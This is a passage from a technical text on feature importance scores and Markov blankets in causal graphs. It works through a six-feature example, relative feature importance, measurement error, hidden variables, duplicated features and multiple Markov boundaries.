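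Of the three features with a zero in this column, one is a cause of Y, one is an effect of Y, and one is neither. A affects Y, and raising A by one unit would raise Y by one unit on average. It scores zero because the whole effect passes through P, which is already known. B has no effect on Y and is related to it only through their common cause P. D is an effect of Y, but a noisier one than C.

### Why a co-parent matters

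S is the least intuitive member of the blanket because S and Y are independent and neither affects the other. S is important only because it contains information about C.

A familiar version of the problem is weighing a cat that won't sit on the scale. The owner steps on the scale holding the cat, then alone. The owner's weight by itself gives no information about the cat's, but the joint reading is hard to interpret without it. Subtracting it from the joint reading gives the cat's weight. In the example, Y is the cat's weight, S is the owner's weight and C is the joint reading. Knowing S removes one of the two sources of error in C as a measurement of Y, which cuts the error variance from 2 to 1.

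The analogy also explains why S has a negative coefficient in the best prediction. For a given joint reading, a heavier owner means a lighter cat. The negative coefficient does not mean that S lowers Y, or even that high values of S tend to go with low values of Y.

The best prediction therefore requires more than the outcome's parents and children. *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2020) states that co-parents are dependent on the outcome given any set that contains a common child. S would lose its value if neither C nor its descendant D were available, which is one way a score depends on the conditioning set. Co-parents are not rare in blankets. The example graph in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (2025) has a blanket of one parent, one child and two co-parents.

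Algorithms that search for the blanket step by step can easily miss co-parents. Tsamardinos and colleagues note that co-parents typically have a very weak marginal association with the outcome, since it can arise only through shared ancestors. Grow-Shrink ranks candidates once, by marginal association, so it considers co-parents late, after it may have added false candidates. Tsamardinos and colleagues propose ranking the remaining candidates again after each addition. In the six-feature example, their method would first add P, which reduces the error from 3 to 1, and then C, which reduces it to 2/3. S becomes informative only after C is added, and including it reduces the error to 1/2. A, B and D would not reduce the error further, so the search stops.

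The prediction is worse without S. People disagree about whether a feature like S should count as important because they use different standards for importance.

### The three roles in one formula

The example is a special case of a result about linear graphs, in which every variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise. Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, derive a formula for the inverse of the covariance matrix of such a graph. Dividing an entry in the row for Y by the diagonal entry of that row, and reversing the sign, gives the weight of a feature in the best linear prediction of Y. Write b(U→V) for the weight of the arrow from U to V, or zero if there is no such arrow. When all noise variances are 1, the weight of X_j is

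[ b(X_j→Y) + b(Y→X_j) − Σ b(X_j→C) · b(Y→C) ] / [ 1 + Σ b(Y→C)² ],

where both sums run over the children C of Y.

The first term in the numerator is nonzero if X_j is a parent of Y, the second is nonzero if it is a child, and the third can be nonzero only if it is a co-parent. If X_j has none of these roles, the numerator is zero, which is the first half of the theorem. The denominator is 1 divided by the error of the best linear prediction. In the six-feature example, the denominator is 2, and the numerators for P, C and S are 1, 1 and −1.

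The formula holds even if the noise is not normal. But then the best linear prediction may not be the best prediction, so a zero weight no longer guarantees conditional independence.

It also shows how the second half can fail. A feature that is both a parent and a co-parent has two nonzero terms, and they can cancel. This happened to X, whose numerator was 1 − 1 · 1 = 0. If the arrow from X to Y had a weight of 0.9 instead, the numerator would be −0.1, and X would have a small positive score. Loh and Bühlmann assume that no such cancellation occurs, and note that it has probability zero if the weights are drawn independently from continuous distributions. *Reliable Causal Discovery with Improved Exact Search and Weaker Assumptions* (2022) gives a more precise requirement for linear models with normal noise, stating two conditions that, given the Markov condition, hold exactly when every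 parent, child and co-parent has a nonzero entry in the inverse covariance matrix.

### From the scores back to the graph

An analyst usually has the scores and wants to know the graph. Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, the analyst could use perfectly accurate scores for the six features to identify the blanket of Y as P, C and S, but could not tell from them which is the parent, the child or the co-parent.

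The following equations show that P could just as well be an effect of Y:

- Y has no parents and a variance of 3
- P = (2/3)Y + noise with variance 2/3
- A = (1/2)P + noise with variance 1/2

B, C, D and S are as before, but Y now causes P and P causes A, which reverses two arrows of the original graph. All the variances and covariances are the same, so with normal noise the joint distribution is the same too. Any score computed from the distribution must therefore be the same under both graphs.

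Comparing conditional with marginal scores can also identify some co-parents. Peña, Björkegren and Tegnér state in *Scalable, Efficient and Correct Learning of Markov Boundaries under the Faithfulness Assumption* that two variables in a faithful graph have an arrow between them exactly when they are dependent given every set of the other variables, including the empty set. S has no marginal importance, so there is no arrow between S and Y. Since S is still in the blanket, it must be a co-parent. However, a co-parent can also have marginal importance, as S would if A were a cause of both S and P.

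Pellet and Elisseeff treat each variable in turn as the outcome and link every pair of variables that are dependent given all the rest. This produces the moral graph, which turns each original arrow into an undirected link and also links any two variables that share a child. In the six-feature example it has seven links, six from the arrows and one between Y and S.

The extra links can only be in triangles, since co-parents and their common child are all linked. The only triangle here is Y, C and S. To check whether a link in it is extra, Pellet and Elisseeff look for a conditioning set that makes the two variables independent. The empty set does this for Y and S, so the link between them must be removed. Because C was not needed to separate them, it must be a collider, which gives Y → C ← S. The arrow between C and D must then point to D, because otherwise C would also be a collider between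 Y and D, and Y and D would have been linked.

The links A–P, P–Y and P–B still have no direction. They can be oriented in four ways without creating a new collider, and no test of conditional independence can tell the four resulting graphs apart. P is a cause of Y in three of them and an effect of Y in the fourth. These tests can therefore recover the direction of three of the six arrows, but not the direction of P–Y, which would matter most to someone hoping to change Y.

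Choosing between the two graphs takes knowledge from outside the scores. Loh and Bühlmann prove that if the noise variances in a linear graph are known up to a common factor, only the true graph minimizes a suitably weighted squared error. The noise variances are all 1 in the original equations, but the reversed version needs variances of 3, 2/3 and 1/2 for Y, P and A. An analyst who knew that the variances were equal could therefore reject the reversed version, although this is a strong assumption to make about a real data set.

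Knowing the order of events is more common. Yang and colleagues select features for predicting hard disk failures in data centres from earlier measurements. A failure cannot cause a measurement taken before it, so the outcome has no children among the features, and hence no co-parents, and its Markov blanket contains only its parents. In such data, if there are no hidden common causes, a feature with positive conditional importance is a direct cause of the outcome, at least relative to the other variables in the graph.

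## How the choice of conditioning set changes the answer

In the six-feature example, S scored 1/6 because the analyst evaluated it with the other five features already known. Other conditioning sets give different scores. The table shows the expected squared error of the best prediction of Y before and after the analyst learns S.

| Already known | Error without S | Error with S | Importance of S |
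|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A, P and B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| all five others | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

S has the highest importance score when we condition on C alone. The score is lower when we also condition on P, because P has already reduced some of the uncertainty about Y. The importance of S is defined only relative to a conditioning set, so none of these figures is its "true" importance. A larger set can either raise or lower the score.

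### Relative feature importance

PFI takes no other feature as known, and CFI takes all of them as known. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, define a score that allows anything in between. Relative feature importance (RFI) works on a fitted model f and any set of variables G that excludes the outcome:

1. Compute the model's expected loss on the original data.
2. Replace X_j with a new value X̃_j, drawn from the distribution of X_j given X_G. The new value keeps its relation to G but is otherwise independent of the outcome and the remaining features.
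3. Compute the expected loss again, without refitting the model, and subtract the first loss from the second.

In symbols,

RFI_j^G = E[L(Y, f(X̃_j, X_-j))] − E[L(Y, f(X))].

RFI equals PFI when the conditioning set G is empty and CFI when G is X_-j. For the optimal predictor in the six-feature example, (P + C − S)/2, the RFI of P is 1 when G is empty, 0.5 when G contains A, 0.25 when it contains A and B, and 0.2 when it contains all the other features. König and colleagues prove that if adding a set N to G changes the score of X_j, then X_j and X_N are dependent given X_G.

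They use this result to audit a model for indirect influence. In their simulation, X_1 is a protected attribute such as age or sex. It affects the outcome by two routes, one through X_2 and then X_3, the other through X_4. A linear regression gives X_1 almost no weight, so its PFI and CFI are both zero. But the scores of X_3 and X_4 fall when the conditioning set G contains X_1, so part of their importance comes from their relation to X_1. If the auditor considers X_2 a legitimate basis for a decision, only the route through X_4 remains suspect, because adding X_1 to a G that already contains X_2 leaves the score of X_3 unchanged but lowers that of X_4 further.

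G may also contain variables absent from the model's training data. In a second simulation, one such variable, C, causes X_2, X_3 and the outcome. Relative to C, the importance of X_3 falls to zero because X_3 was only a proxy for C. X_2 keeps part of its score because it also affects the outcome directly, and X_1 keeps all of its score because it is unrelated to C.

### When RFI reveals dependence given G

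Ewald and colleagues show that extra conditions must hold for a positive RFI to prove that X_j and Y are dependent given X_G. Let R be the set of features that are neither X_j nor in G.

- **Nonzero score:** X_j and Y are dependent given X_G, provided that X_j ⟂ X_R | X_G, Y.
- **Zero score:** X_j and Y are independent given X_G, provided that the same condition holds, that X_j ⟂ X_R | X_G, and that the model is the optimal predictor under cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome).

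The independence conditions are necessary because redrawing X_j breaks its links with both R and Y. In the six-feature example, shuffling S raises the optimal predictor's error from 0.5 to 1, so S has an RFI of 0.5 with G empty, although S and Y are independent. In the cat example, the model now subtracts the wrong owner's weight from the joint reading. The first condition fails here because S and C are dependent given Y. By contrast, D explains half the variance of Y on its own, but its RFI is zero whatever G contains because the optimal predictor ignores it.

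When G contains all the other features, R is empty and the independence conditions hold trivially. The conditions are demanding for smaller sets, and an analyst who wants to learn about the data can more simply train one model on G and another on G plus X_j, then compare their errors. The table for S makes this comparison with optimal predictors. Ewald and colleagues show that if both models are optimal under squared error or cross-entropy, a nonzero difference implies dependence given X_G, and that under cross-entropy a zero difference implies independence. RFI is better for examining an existing model, since refitting would replace that model.

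### The same feature on different lists

Conditioning on "all the other features" is still a choice, because that set depends on what someone decided to measure. The next table gives LOCO scores on optimal predictors for four versions of the six-feature data set.

| Features in the data set | A | P | B | C | D | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all six | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.167 |
| A, P, B and S only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
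| all except P | 0.025 | – | 0.067 | 0.257 | 0 | 0.257 |
| all six, but P with noise | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.229 | 0 | 0.229 |

With only A, P, B and S, the best prediction of Y is P, with an error of 1. Without P, the best prediction is (A + B)/2, with an error of 1.5. P's score is now five times what it was before, because C and S no longer provide a second estimate of Y. S's score drops to zero because the data set contains no common effect of S and Y.

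This shorter list is right for a forecaster who must predict Y before C and D exist. It can also be right when conditions will change. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, studies which features keep the same relation to the outcome across environments, such as hospitals with different equipment. To find the "stable blanket" in a graph without hidden variables or cycles, one first discards every child of the outcome that the change directly affects, along with that child's descendants. The stable blanket is the smallest set of remaining features that makes the outcome independent of the rest of them. If hospitals measure C differently, C and D are discarded, and the stable blanket of Y is P alone. Predictions from P are less accurate than those from the full Markov blanket, but they remain valid across hospitals.

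Once P is removed, A and B are no longer redundant, since only P made them so. Dropping A then raises the error from 0.6 to 0.625, and dropping B raises it to 2/3. B scores higher than A, even though A affects Y and B does not, because B predicts the missing P better. The variance of P is 2/3 given B and 1 given A.

An analyst who deletes features by score can run into this problem without noticing. P has the lowest positive score in the full data set, so it looks like the least important of the useful features. Once P is deleted, the zeros for A and B no longer apply, and the analyst must recompute all the scores.

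### Imperfect measurements

In the last row of the table, the analyst records P as Q, with an independent error of variance 1. A, B and Q each contribute one unit of precision about P, which leaves P with a variance of 1/3. The best prediction of Y then has an error of 4/7. Dropping A raises the error to 7/12, so A scores 7/12 − 4/7 = 1/84. Dropping B raises it to 3/5, so B scores 1/35. Both would score zero if the analyst had recorded P exactly.

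Q also scores 1/35, the same as B. Each equals P plus noise of variance 1, so swapping them would leave the joint distribution unchanged. The analyst regards Q as a measurement of the cause and B as a side effect, but can't distinguish them using any score computed from the data. Measuring P more accurately reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since A still scores 1/1200 when the error variance is 0.1 instead of 1.

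Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe the consequences for the social sciences, where researchers often claim that one trait predicts an outcome "over and above" another. They simulate 120 summer days on which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths have a correlation of 0.49, which falls to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves a correlation of 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning 40% of their variance reflected the true temperature, which is fairly typical of a single question in psychology. In 10,000 repetitions, the spurious correlation appeared 92% of the time.

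Larger samples make this worse. Given Q and the other features, A and Y have a partial correlation of 1/7 in absolute value. A conventional test at the 5% level would detect this correlation in about 28% of samples of 100 rows and in more than 99% of samples of 1,000. At a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, Westfall and Yarkoni find false-positive rates of 9% with 300 people and 25% with 30,000, even though the larger study involved weaker correlations. The false-positive rate typically peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range, the measurements are so poor that the test rarely detects anything.

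A positive score for A is correct under the zero-importance rule, because A adds information about Y beyond Q, B, C, D and S. But the score does not show that A adds information beyond P. Drawing conclusions about P requires a model of the measurement error. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat the true variable as unobserved, but these work only if their assumptions about the error are correct.

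### Hidden variables and collider paths

P was a single missing variable, and its absence brought in only its immediate neighbours. Several hidden variables can bring in features much further away. Suppose that H_1 and H_2 are hidden, that the analyst measures V, W and U, and that

- Y = H_1 + noise
- V = H_1 + H_2
- W = H_2 + U

where H_1, H_2, U and the noise are independent standard normal variables. If the analyst could see everything, the Markov blanket of Y would be H_1 alone. Without H_1, the best prediction of Y is V − W + U, because this combination equals H_1 exactly. Its error is 1. Leaving out U raises the error by 1/3, leaving out W raises it by 1/2, and leaving out V raises it by 1. So U has positive importance even though it has no cause or effect in common with Y.

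Replacing the hidden causes with double-headed arrows gives the earlier path Y ↔ V ↔ W ← U. Xiang proves that everything on such a path belongs to the blanket, because conditioning on each collider opens the path to the next variable. The process ends at U because no arrowhead points into it, so conditioning on U blocks any path that continues beyond it.

*Forward-Backward Selection with Early Dropping* (Borboudakis and Tsamardinos, 2017) gives a shorter version of the general rule for Markov blankets with hidden variables. Assuming faithfulness, the blanket consists of all variables adjacent to the outcome or connected to it by a collider path, which is a path where every variable between the ends is a collider.

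Long collider paths also make the blanket harder to find, since each feature on the path becomes informative only after the previous ones are in the set. The algorithm of Borboudakis and Tsamardinos saves time by dropping features that look uninformative given those already selected. They prove that one extra pass over the dropped features is enough to find the blanket when there are no hidden variables, given faithfulness and perfect independence tests. With hidden variables, their guarantee requires repeating the passes until no more features enter.

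### Dropping or replacing a measurement

The doctor in Ewald and colleagues' example may ask whether a biomarker is associated with a disease, whether measuring it is still necessary, or whether a particular set G of other biomarkers can replace it. The third question requires conditioning on G. A single score can't be used to answer more than one of these questions at a time.

Replacement is not symmetric. In the six-feature example, P can replace A because A adds nothing once P is known, but A cannot replace P because adding P to A reduces the error from 2 to 1.

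An imperfect replacement may also be good enough. Ewald and colleagues simulate an outcome Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4X_5 + noise, in which X_4 is a slightly noisy copy of X_3. They state that only X_5 is associated with Y given all the other features. This is strictly wrong, because X_4 directly causes Y and X_3 does not completely determine X_4. When the noise in the copy has a standard deviation of 0.1, the optimal LOCO score under squared error is about 0.02 for X_4 and 2.01 for X_5. Treating 0.02 as zero is reasonable for someone who wants to avoid measuring X_4, but not for someone who wants to reconstruct the graph.

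### Good and bad controls

Researchers estimating the effect of one variable on another also have to choose a conditioning set, whose members they call controls. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) defines a good control as one that reduces the bias in the estimated effect, a bad control as one that increases it, and a neutral control as one that does neither. The controls should block every non-causal path between the two variables and leave the causal paths alone.

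Conditioning on all the other features does not follow this principle. In the six-feature example, it gives the wrong effect for every feature with a nonzero effect or weight.

| Feature | Effect on Y of raising it by one unit | Weight in the best prediction from all six |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| P | 1 | ½ |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | ½ |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| S | 0 | −½ |

For the effect of A, P is a bad control because the whole effect passes through it. B is also a bad control because it carries information about P. Controlling for B alone cuts the estimate from 1 to ½. For the effect of P, the bad controls are C and D, which are effects of the outcome. A is a neutral control, but including it makes the estimate less precise because it leaves less variation in P. A regression of Y on P alone gives the correct answer of 1.

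Bad controls have caused confusion in epidemiology. Cinelli and colleagues discuss the finding that babies of smokers die more often than other babies overall, but less often among babies with a low birth weight. This reversal can occur even if smoking does not protect small babies. Birth defects and malnutrition also reduce birth weight, and they are more dangerous than smoking. A small baby whose mother does not smoke is more likely to have one of these problems, so controlling for birth weight can make smoking look beneficial.

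Controlling for variables that precede the treatment can also introduce bias, although many textbooks recommend it. Cinelli and colleagues give an example about whether one person's civic engagement encourages another's. Whether two people are friends depends on the personal traits of both, such as altruism, and each person's traits also affect their own engagement. Friendship is therefore a collider between the two people's traits. If those traits are hidden, studying only pairs of friends creates an association between their levels of engagement even if neither person influences the other. Collider paths like this one also enlarge a Markov blanket. A forecaster who knows that two people are friends can use the association to predict one's engagement from the other's, but it biases an estimate of how much one influences the other.

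Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025) suggest, in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, that an analyst can use RFI to condition only on known confounders. The conditions for reading RFI as dependence given G still apply, and even with good controls, an importance score does not measure the size of an effect. Sometimes no suitable set exists. If friendship also increased the second person's engagement, leaving it out would leave one non-causal path open, and including it would open another. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that the effect then cannot be identified from the measured variables, and that researchers can make progress only by assuming limits on the strength of the hidden causes or of friendship's direct effect.

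## Duplicated features and cancelling effects: where the graph and the data disagree

Every parent, child and co-parent of the outcome is sure to score above zero only if the data are faithful to the graph. Exact duplicates and cancelling effects break faithfulness. So does parity, where the outcome depends on a combination of features but on none of them separately. The consequences differ:

| Case | Blanket in the graph | Features with positive scores | Markov boundaries of Y |
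|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 causes Y, and X_2 is an exact copy of X_1 | X_1 | none | {X_1} and {X_2} |
| P causes Y, both cause C, and the dependences cancel | P, C | C | {C} |
| Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads | both coins | both coins | {both coins} |

With the coins, the scores agree with the graph, but many algorithms that search for the blanket find nothing.

### Exact duplicates

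Suppose a data set on ice cream sales records the temperature in Celsius in one column and in Fahrenheit in another. Each column is redundant given the other, so both score zero under the zero-importance rule. Deleting either column loses no information, but deleting both removes the temperature from the data.

Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021) point out in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions* that if every feature in a Markov boundary has a copy, no feature is strongly relevant. They call this counter-intuitive and divide weakly relevant features into replaceable ones, which belong to some solutions but not all, and redundant ones, which belong to none. In the 1994 puzzle with five binary features, X_2 and X_4 are replaceable. In the six-feature example, A, B and D are redundant.

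### The intersection property

The rule of probability that fails for duplicates is the intersection property. For any sets of features A, B and Z, it states:

if Y ⟂ A | B, Z and Y ⟂ B | A, Z, then Y ⟂ {A, B} | Z.

In words, if A and B are each redundant given the other, then they are redundant together. Liu and Liu note that the property holds whenever the distribution is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values can occur. To see why, write the two premises as

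P(y | a, b, z) = P(y | b, z) = P(y | a, z).

When a is fixed and b changes, P(y | a, z) stays the same, so P(y | b, z) must too. If every a can occur with every b, then P(y | b, z) is the same for all b, and neither A nor B carries any information about Y once Z is known. This argument fails for the two temperature columns because 20 °C only ever occurs with 68 °F, so b cannot change while a is fixed.

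The property can also fail without exact copies. Suppose A can be low, medium or high, and Y depends only on whether A is high. B is high exactly when A is high, and is otherwise low or medium at random. Neither feature determines the other, but both carry the same information about Y. Statnikov and Aliferis (2010), in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity*, construct a small gene network with two such genes, A and B. The disease has two boundaries, {A, C} and {B, C}, however much data is collected.

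When the intersection property does hold, the Markov boundary is unique. Suppose Y had two different boundaries, M and N. Once the shared features and those only in N were known, those only in M would add no information about Y, and vice versa. By the intersection property, both groups would then be redundant given the shared features alone, so the shared features would already form a blanket. But no smaller subset of a boundary is a blanket, so M and N must be the same set. *Confounding Equivalence in Causal Inference* (2012) proves uniqueness from five general rules of conditional independence, including the intersection property, and concludes that an analyst who removes redundant features one at a time always ends at the same boundary. With duplicated features, the copy that remains depends on the order of removal.

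Some duplicated features leave the boundary of Y unchanged. Adding a copy of A to the six-feature example violates the intersection property, but the boundary is still P, C and S because neither A nor its copy belongs to it.

### How often real data have several boundaries

Statnikov and colleagues say that data with several Markov boundaries are common in practice. Their family of algorithms, TIE*, can find all of these boundaries. It finds one, deletes some of that boundary's features from the data, and searches the remaining features for a new set. If the new set predicts the outcome as well as the original boundary, it is another Markov boundary. They compared TIE* with 26 other algorithms and variants on 15 data sets.

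Statnikov and Aliferis had earlier used TIE* to study why different analyses of the same gene data produce different lists of predictive genes. One explanation is that the datasets are too small to distinguish good lists from slightly worse ones. They tested this by generating up to 30,000 samples from a model built to resemble real gene expression data. The number of equally predictive lists fell at first as samples were added, but stopped falling at about 4,500 samples. Between 53 and 279 lists remained, even after excluding any list that contained another. Statnikov and Aliferis conclude that small datasets only partly explain why there are so many lists, and that the rest comes from redundancy among the genes.

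Other kinds of data show less duplication. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos searched 11 data sets with between 46 and 970 variables and found a single solution in seven. The other four had between 1 and 19 additional solutions. In the data set with 19 additional solutions, all 20 shared 212 features, so most of the selected features had no substitute.

Both studies count feature sets as equivalent when statistical tests find no difference between them, which is weaker than showing that they carry the same information. The tests may not distinguish a near-copy from an exact copy until the sample is large enough. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos found that the number of solutions tended to fall as sample size grew, and was often in the millions for small samples. They used large samples to limit false equivalences, but their tests relied on linear and logistic regression, so they could miss nonlinear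 differences between features.

### Near-duplicates

Real features are more often near duplicates than exact duplicates. In a linear model, a feature's LOCO score is its squared weight times its variance given the other features, so the scores of near duplicates shrink continuously to zero as the features become more alike.

Let X_1 and X_2 be normal variables with variance 1 and correlation r, and let Y = ½X_1 + ½X_2 + noise. Each feature has variance 1 − r² given the other, so its importance score is ¼(1 − r²). Dropping both raises the error by the variance of ½X_1 + ½X_2, which is ½(1 + r).

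| Correlation | Score of each feature | Rise in error when both are dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two scores add up to a fraction 1 − r of the joint loss, where r is the correlation between the features. At a correlation of 0.99 they add up to 1% of it, which is why some critics complain that conditional scores undervalue correlated features.

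The Markov boundary, by contrast, changes abruptly when the correlation reaches 1. It is unique and contains both features at any lower correlation, but at exactly 1 either feature alone is a boundary. Positivity therefore guarantees a unique answer in theory, but with a correlation of 0.99 an analyst may need a very large sample to find it.

### Cancelling dependences

A parent can also score zero without having a copy, as X did in the earlier example where X causes Y and both cause Z. Call the two features P and C here. All the arrows have a weight of 1, and P and the noise terms have a variance of 1, so the covariance of P and Y given C is

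cov(P, Y) − cov(P, C) · cov(Y, C) / var(C) = 1 − 2 · 3/6 = 0.

For normal variables this means conditional independence. Two opposing dependences cancel. Raising P raises Y, so a high P indicates a high Y. But for a given value of C, a higher P leaves less of C for Y to account for, so a high P also indicates a low Y.

P scores 0 and C scores 0.5, whereas duplicates both score 0. The boundary is {C} alone. P doesn't help a forecaster who already has C, but it does help someone who wants to change Y, because raising P by one unit raises Y by one unit on average. Removing C from the conditioning set raises P's score from 0 to 1.

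Cancellation between two causal routes has the opposite effect on the scores. Cold weather cools a house but also makes the thermostat turn up the heating, so the outdoor temperature may be unrelated to the indoor temperature. Suppose that M = −X + noise and Y = X + M + noise, again with variances of 1. X has no marginal importance because its direct effect on Y and its effect through M cancel, but its score given M is 0.5. Conditioning on everything else therefore reveals the cancellation here, although it caused the cancellation in the example with P and C.

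Effects can nearly cancel without the coincidence that exact cancellation requires. If the effect of P on Y were 0.9 instead of 1, P's score would be only 0.0009, and a conventional test at the 5% level would need about 4,400 rows for an 80% chance of detecting it. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) show in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* that, in linear models with normal noise, weights that nearly violate faithfulness can make up a large share of all possible weights, even though exactly unfaithful weights have probability zero. Their condition is stricter than the zero-importance rule needs because it covers many conditioning sets.

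A calculation for the three variables P, Y and C gives a rough idea of the risk under the rule itself. The three weights are drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and the noise variances stay at 1. Among the draws in which the effect of P on Y is larger than 0.3 in absolute value, about 8% give P and Y a partial correlation below 0.1. None would if P had no effect on C. A conventional test detects a partial correlation of 0.1 in only about one in six samples of 100 rows. In a graph with ten separate such triangles, each with a direct effect above 0.3, the chance that at least one has a partial correlation below 0.1 is 57%. Real effects do not follow a uniform distribution, so these figures illustrate the problem rather than estimate its frequency.

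### Parity and stepwise searches

A stairwell lamp with two switches, one on each floor, works like the two-coin example. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, knowing one switch's position doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both tells you for certain. Logicians call this relation exclusive or (XOR).

Composition fails here. Under this property, if Y is independent of A given Z and of B given Z, then Y is independent of A and B together given Z. Liu and Liu state that composition follows from faithfulness. Jointly normal variables always satisfy it, because an outcome uncorrelated with two features is also uncorrelated with any weighted sum of them.

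Without composition, a stepwise search such as Grow-Shrink may never add a feature, as happened with the two coins. If an informative feature is duplicated, the version in *Learning general conditional independence structures via the neighbourhood lattice* (2022) adds every informative feature at once, including both copies, and then removes whichever copy it checks first. Its answer can therefore depend on the order of the columns.

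The failure with the switches again requires exact balance. If one switch is up 60% of the time, the position of the other becomes informative about the lamp and the search can begin. But if it is up 51% of the time, the other switch changes the probability that the lamp is on by only two percentage points. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take nearly 20,000 rows.

Testing each feature given all the others finds both switches immediately, and *Recursive Causal Discovery* (2024) explains why many algorithms do not do this. The approach needs only one test per pair of variables, but each test conditions on a large set. With 20 binary features, for example, the other 19 have 524,288 possible combinations of values, and a sample of 10,000 rows is missing nearly all of them. Grow-Shrink and its successors instead run more tests with smaller conditioning sets.

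A model can avoid this by generalizing across combinations, but only if it can represent the interaction. A linear regression gives both switches a weight of zero, so their LOCO scores are also zero. A decision tree can represent the rule, but the training algorithm usually chooses each split by how much it immediately improves the predictions, and a first split on either switch doesn't improve them.

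An analyst can instead start with all the features and remove the redundant ones, which keeps both switches if the model is flexible enough. The search could also add features in pairs. With 100 features, this means checking 4,950 pairs, and it would still miss an outcome that depends on the parity of three features. Checking every triple would mean 161,700 combinations.

### Scoring groups of features

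Before choosing a remedy for duplicates, an analyst can check whether one is needed. Wang and Wang (2017), in *Causal inference in degenerate systems*, prove that the features that belong to every Markov boundary are exactly the "essential" ones, which correspond to the strongly relevant features, and that the boundary is unique if and only if these features form a boundary by themselves. The analyst can therefore retrain the model using only the features with positive scores. If the predictions become clearly worse, several of the dropped features share information that their zero scores don't reflect. In the 1994 puzzle, only X_1 has a positive score, and a model using X_1 alone does no better than chance.

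One remedy is to score features in groups. A group's score is the rise in error when the analyst drops all its members and refits the model. With a suitable loss, such as a strictly proper scoring rule, the score is zero exactly when the outcome is independent of the whole group given the remaining features, or equivalently, when at least one Markov boundary has no member in the group. The two temperature columns each score zero, but as a group they score as much as either would if the other were not in the data.

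Choosing the groups is harder. *Multi-label Causal Variable Discovery* (2020) gives an example of an outcome with four boundaries: {A, B, F}, {C, B, F}, {A, D, E, F} and {C, D, E, F}. A and C can replace each other, while B can only be replaced by D and E together. Only F has a positive score on its own. A and C have a positive score as a group. D and E as a group still score zero because B remains, but the group {B, D, E} has a positive score.

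Grouping features by pairwise correlation may miss relations among three or more features. If a table lists a household's two incomes and their total, any two of the columns determine the third, yet the two incomes may be uncorrelated. Scoring every possible group is impractical, since 20 features form more than a million groups. A positive group score also does not show that every feature in the group matters, because adding a column of random numbers to a useful group leaves its score unchanged.

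Grouping does not solve cancellation. P and C have a positive score as a group, but so does C alone. To find out whether P affects Y, the analyst needs either to know that C comes after Y and leave it out, or to run an experiment.

### Representatives and lists of boundaries

Another remedy for duplicates is to keep one feature from each group and discard the rest. In the near-duplicate example with a correlation of 0.9, discarding X_2 raises the error by only 0.048, but it raises the score of X_1 from 0.048 to 0.90. The new score includes information that X_1 shares with X_2, so it does not show that X_1 is the one that matters.

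In Statnikov and Aliferis's gene network, A is a cause of the disease, whereas B is related to it only through confounding. They warn that an algorithm that returns {B, C} has found an optimal set of predictors but may lead biologists to study the wrong gene. Biologists cannot tell from the data alone which gene to choose. Wang and Wang prove that when an outcome has several Markov boundaries, no measure of causal effects that can be computed from the distribution meets a set of natural criteria. Forecasters can pick the cheapest or most reliable measurement, but researchers looking for causes need outside knowledge to choose among variables that predict equally well.

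A third option is to report all the boundaries. This shows which features can be replaced and by what, but the list may be very long. If each of ten features in a boundary has an exact copy, there are 2^10 = 1,024 boundaries. Shortcuts can miss most of them. In simulated data with 72 boundaries, TIE* found all 72, while a method that deleted each set it found before searching again found only one, because all the boundaries had a feature in common. KIAMB, a randomized search that Peña and colleagues developed in *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries*, can be run repeatedly, but it found none of the 72 because it needed more data.

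Borboudakis and Tsamardinos make long lists of solutions easier to read by drawing them as a graph in which each route from start to finish is one solution. For a data set on violent crime, the graph shows three solutions in five nodes. The first node holds the five features that all three share, and features 11 and 73 appear as alternatives. A table of individual importance scores could not show that one of those two is needed.

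## Which importance scores are zero exactly when they should be

If we know the full distribution and use optimal predictors, we can calculate every importance score exactly and see which features get zero. The table gives these scores, all based on squared error, for the six-feature example, in which the best prediction of Y is (P + C − S)/2. Under the zero-importance rule, a score must be positive for P, C and S and zero for A, B and D.

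| Feature | LOCO | CFI | PFI | Conditional SAGE | Marginal SAGE | MinShap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.66 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| S | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

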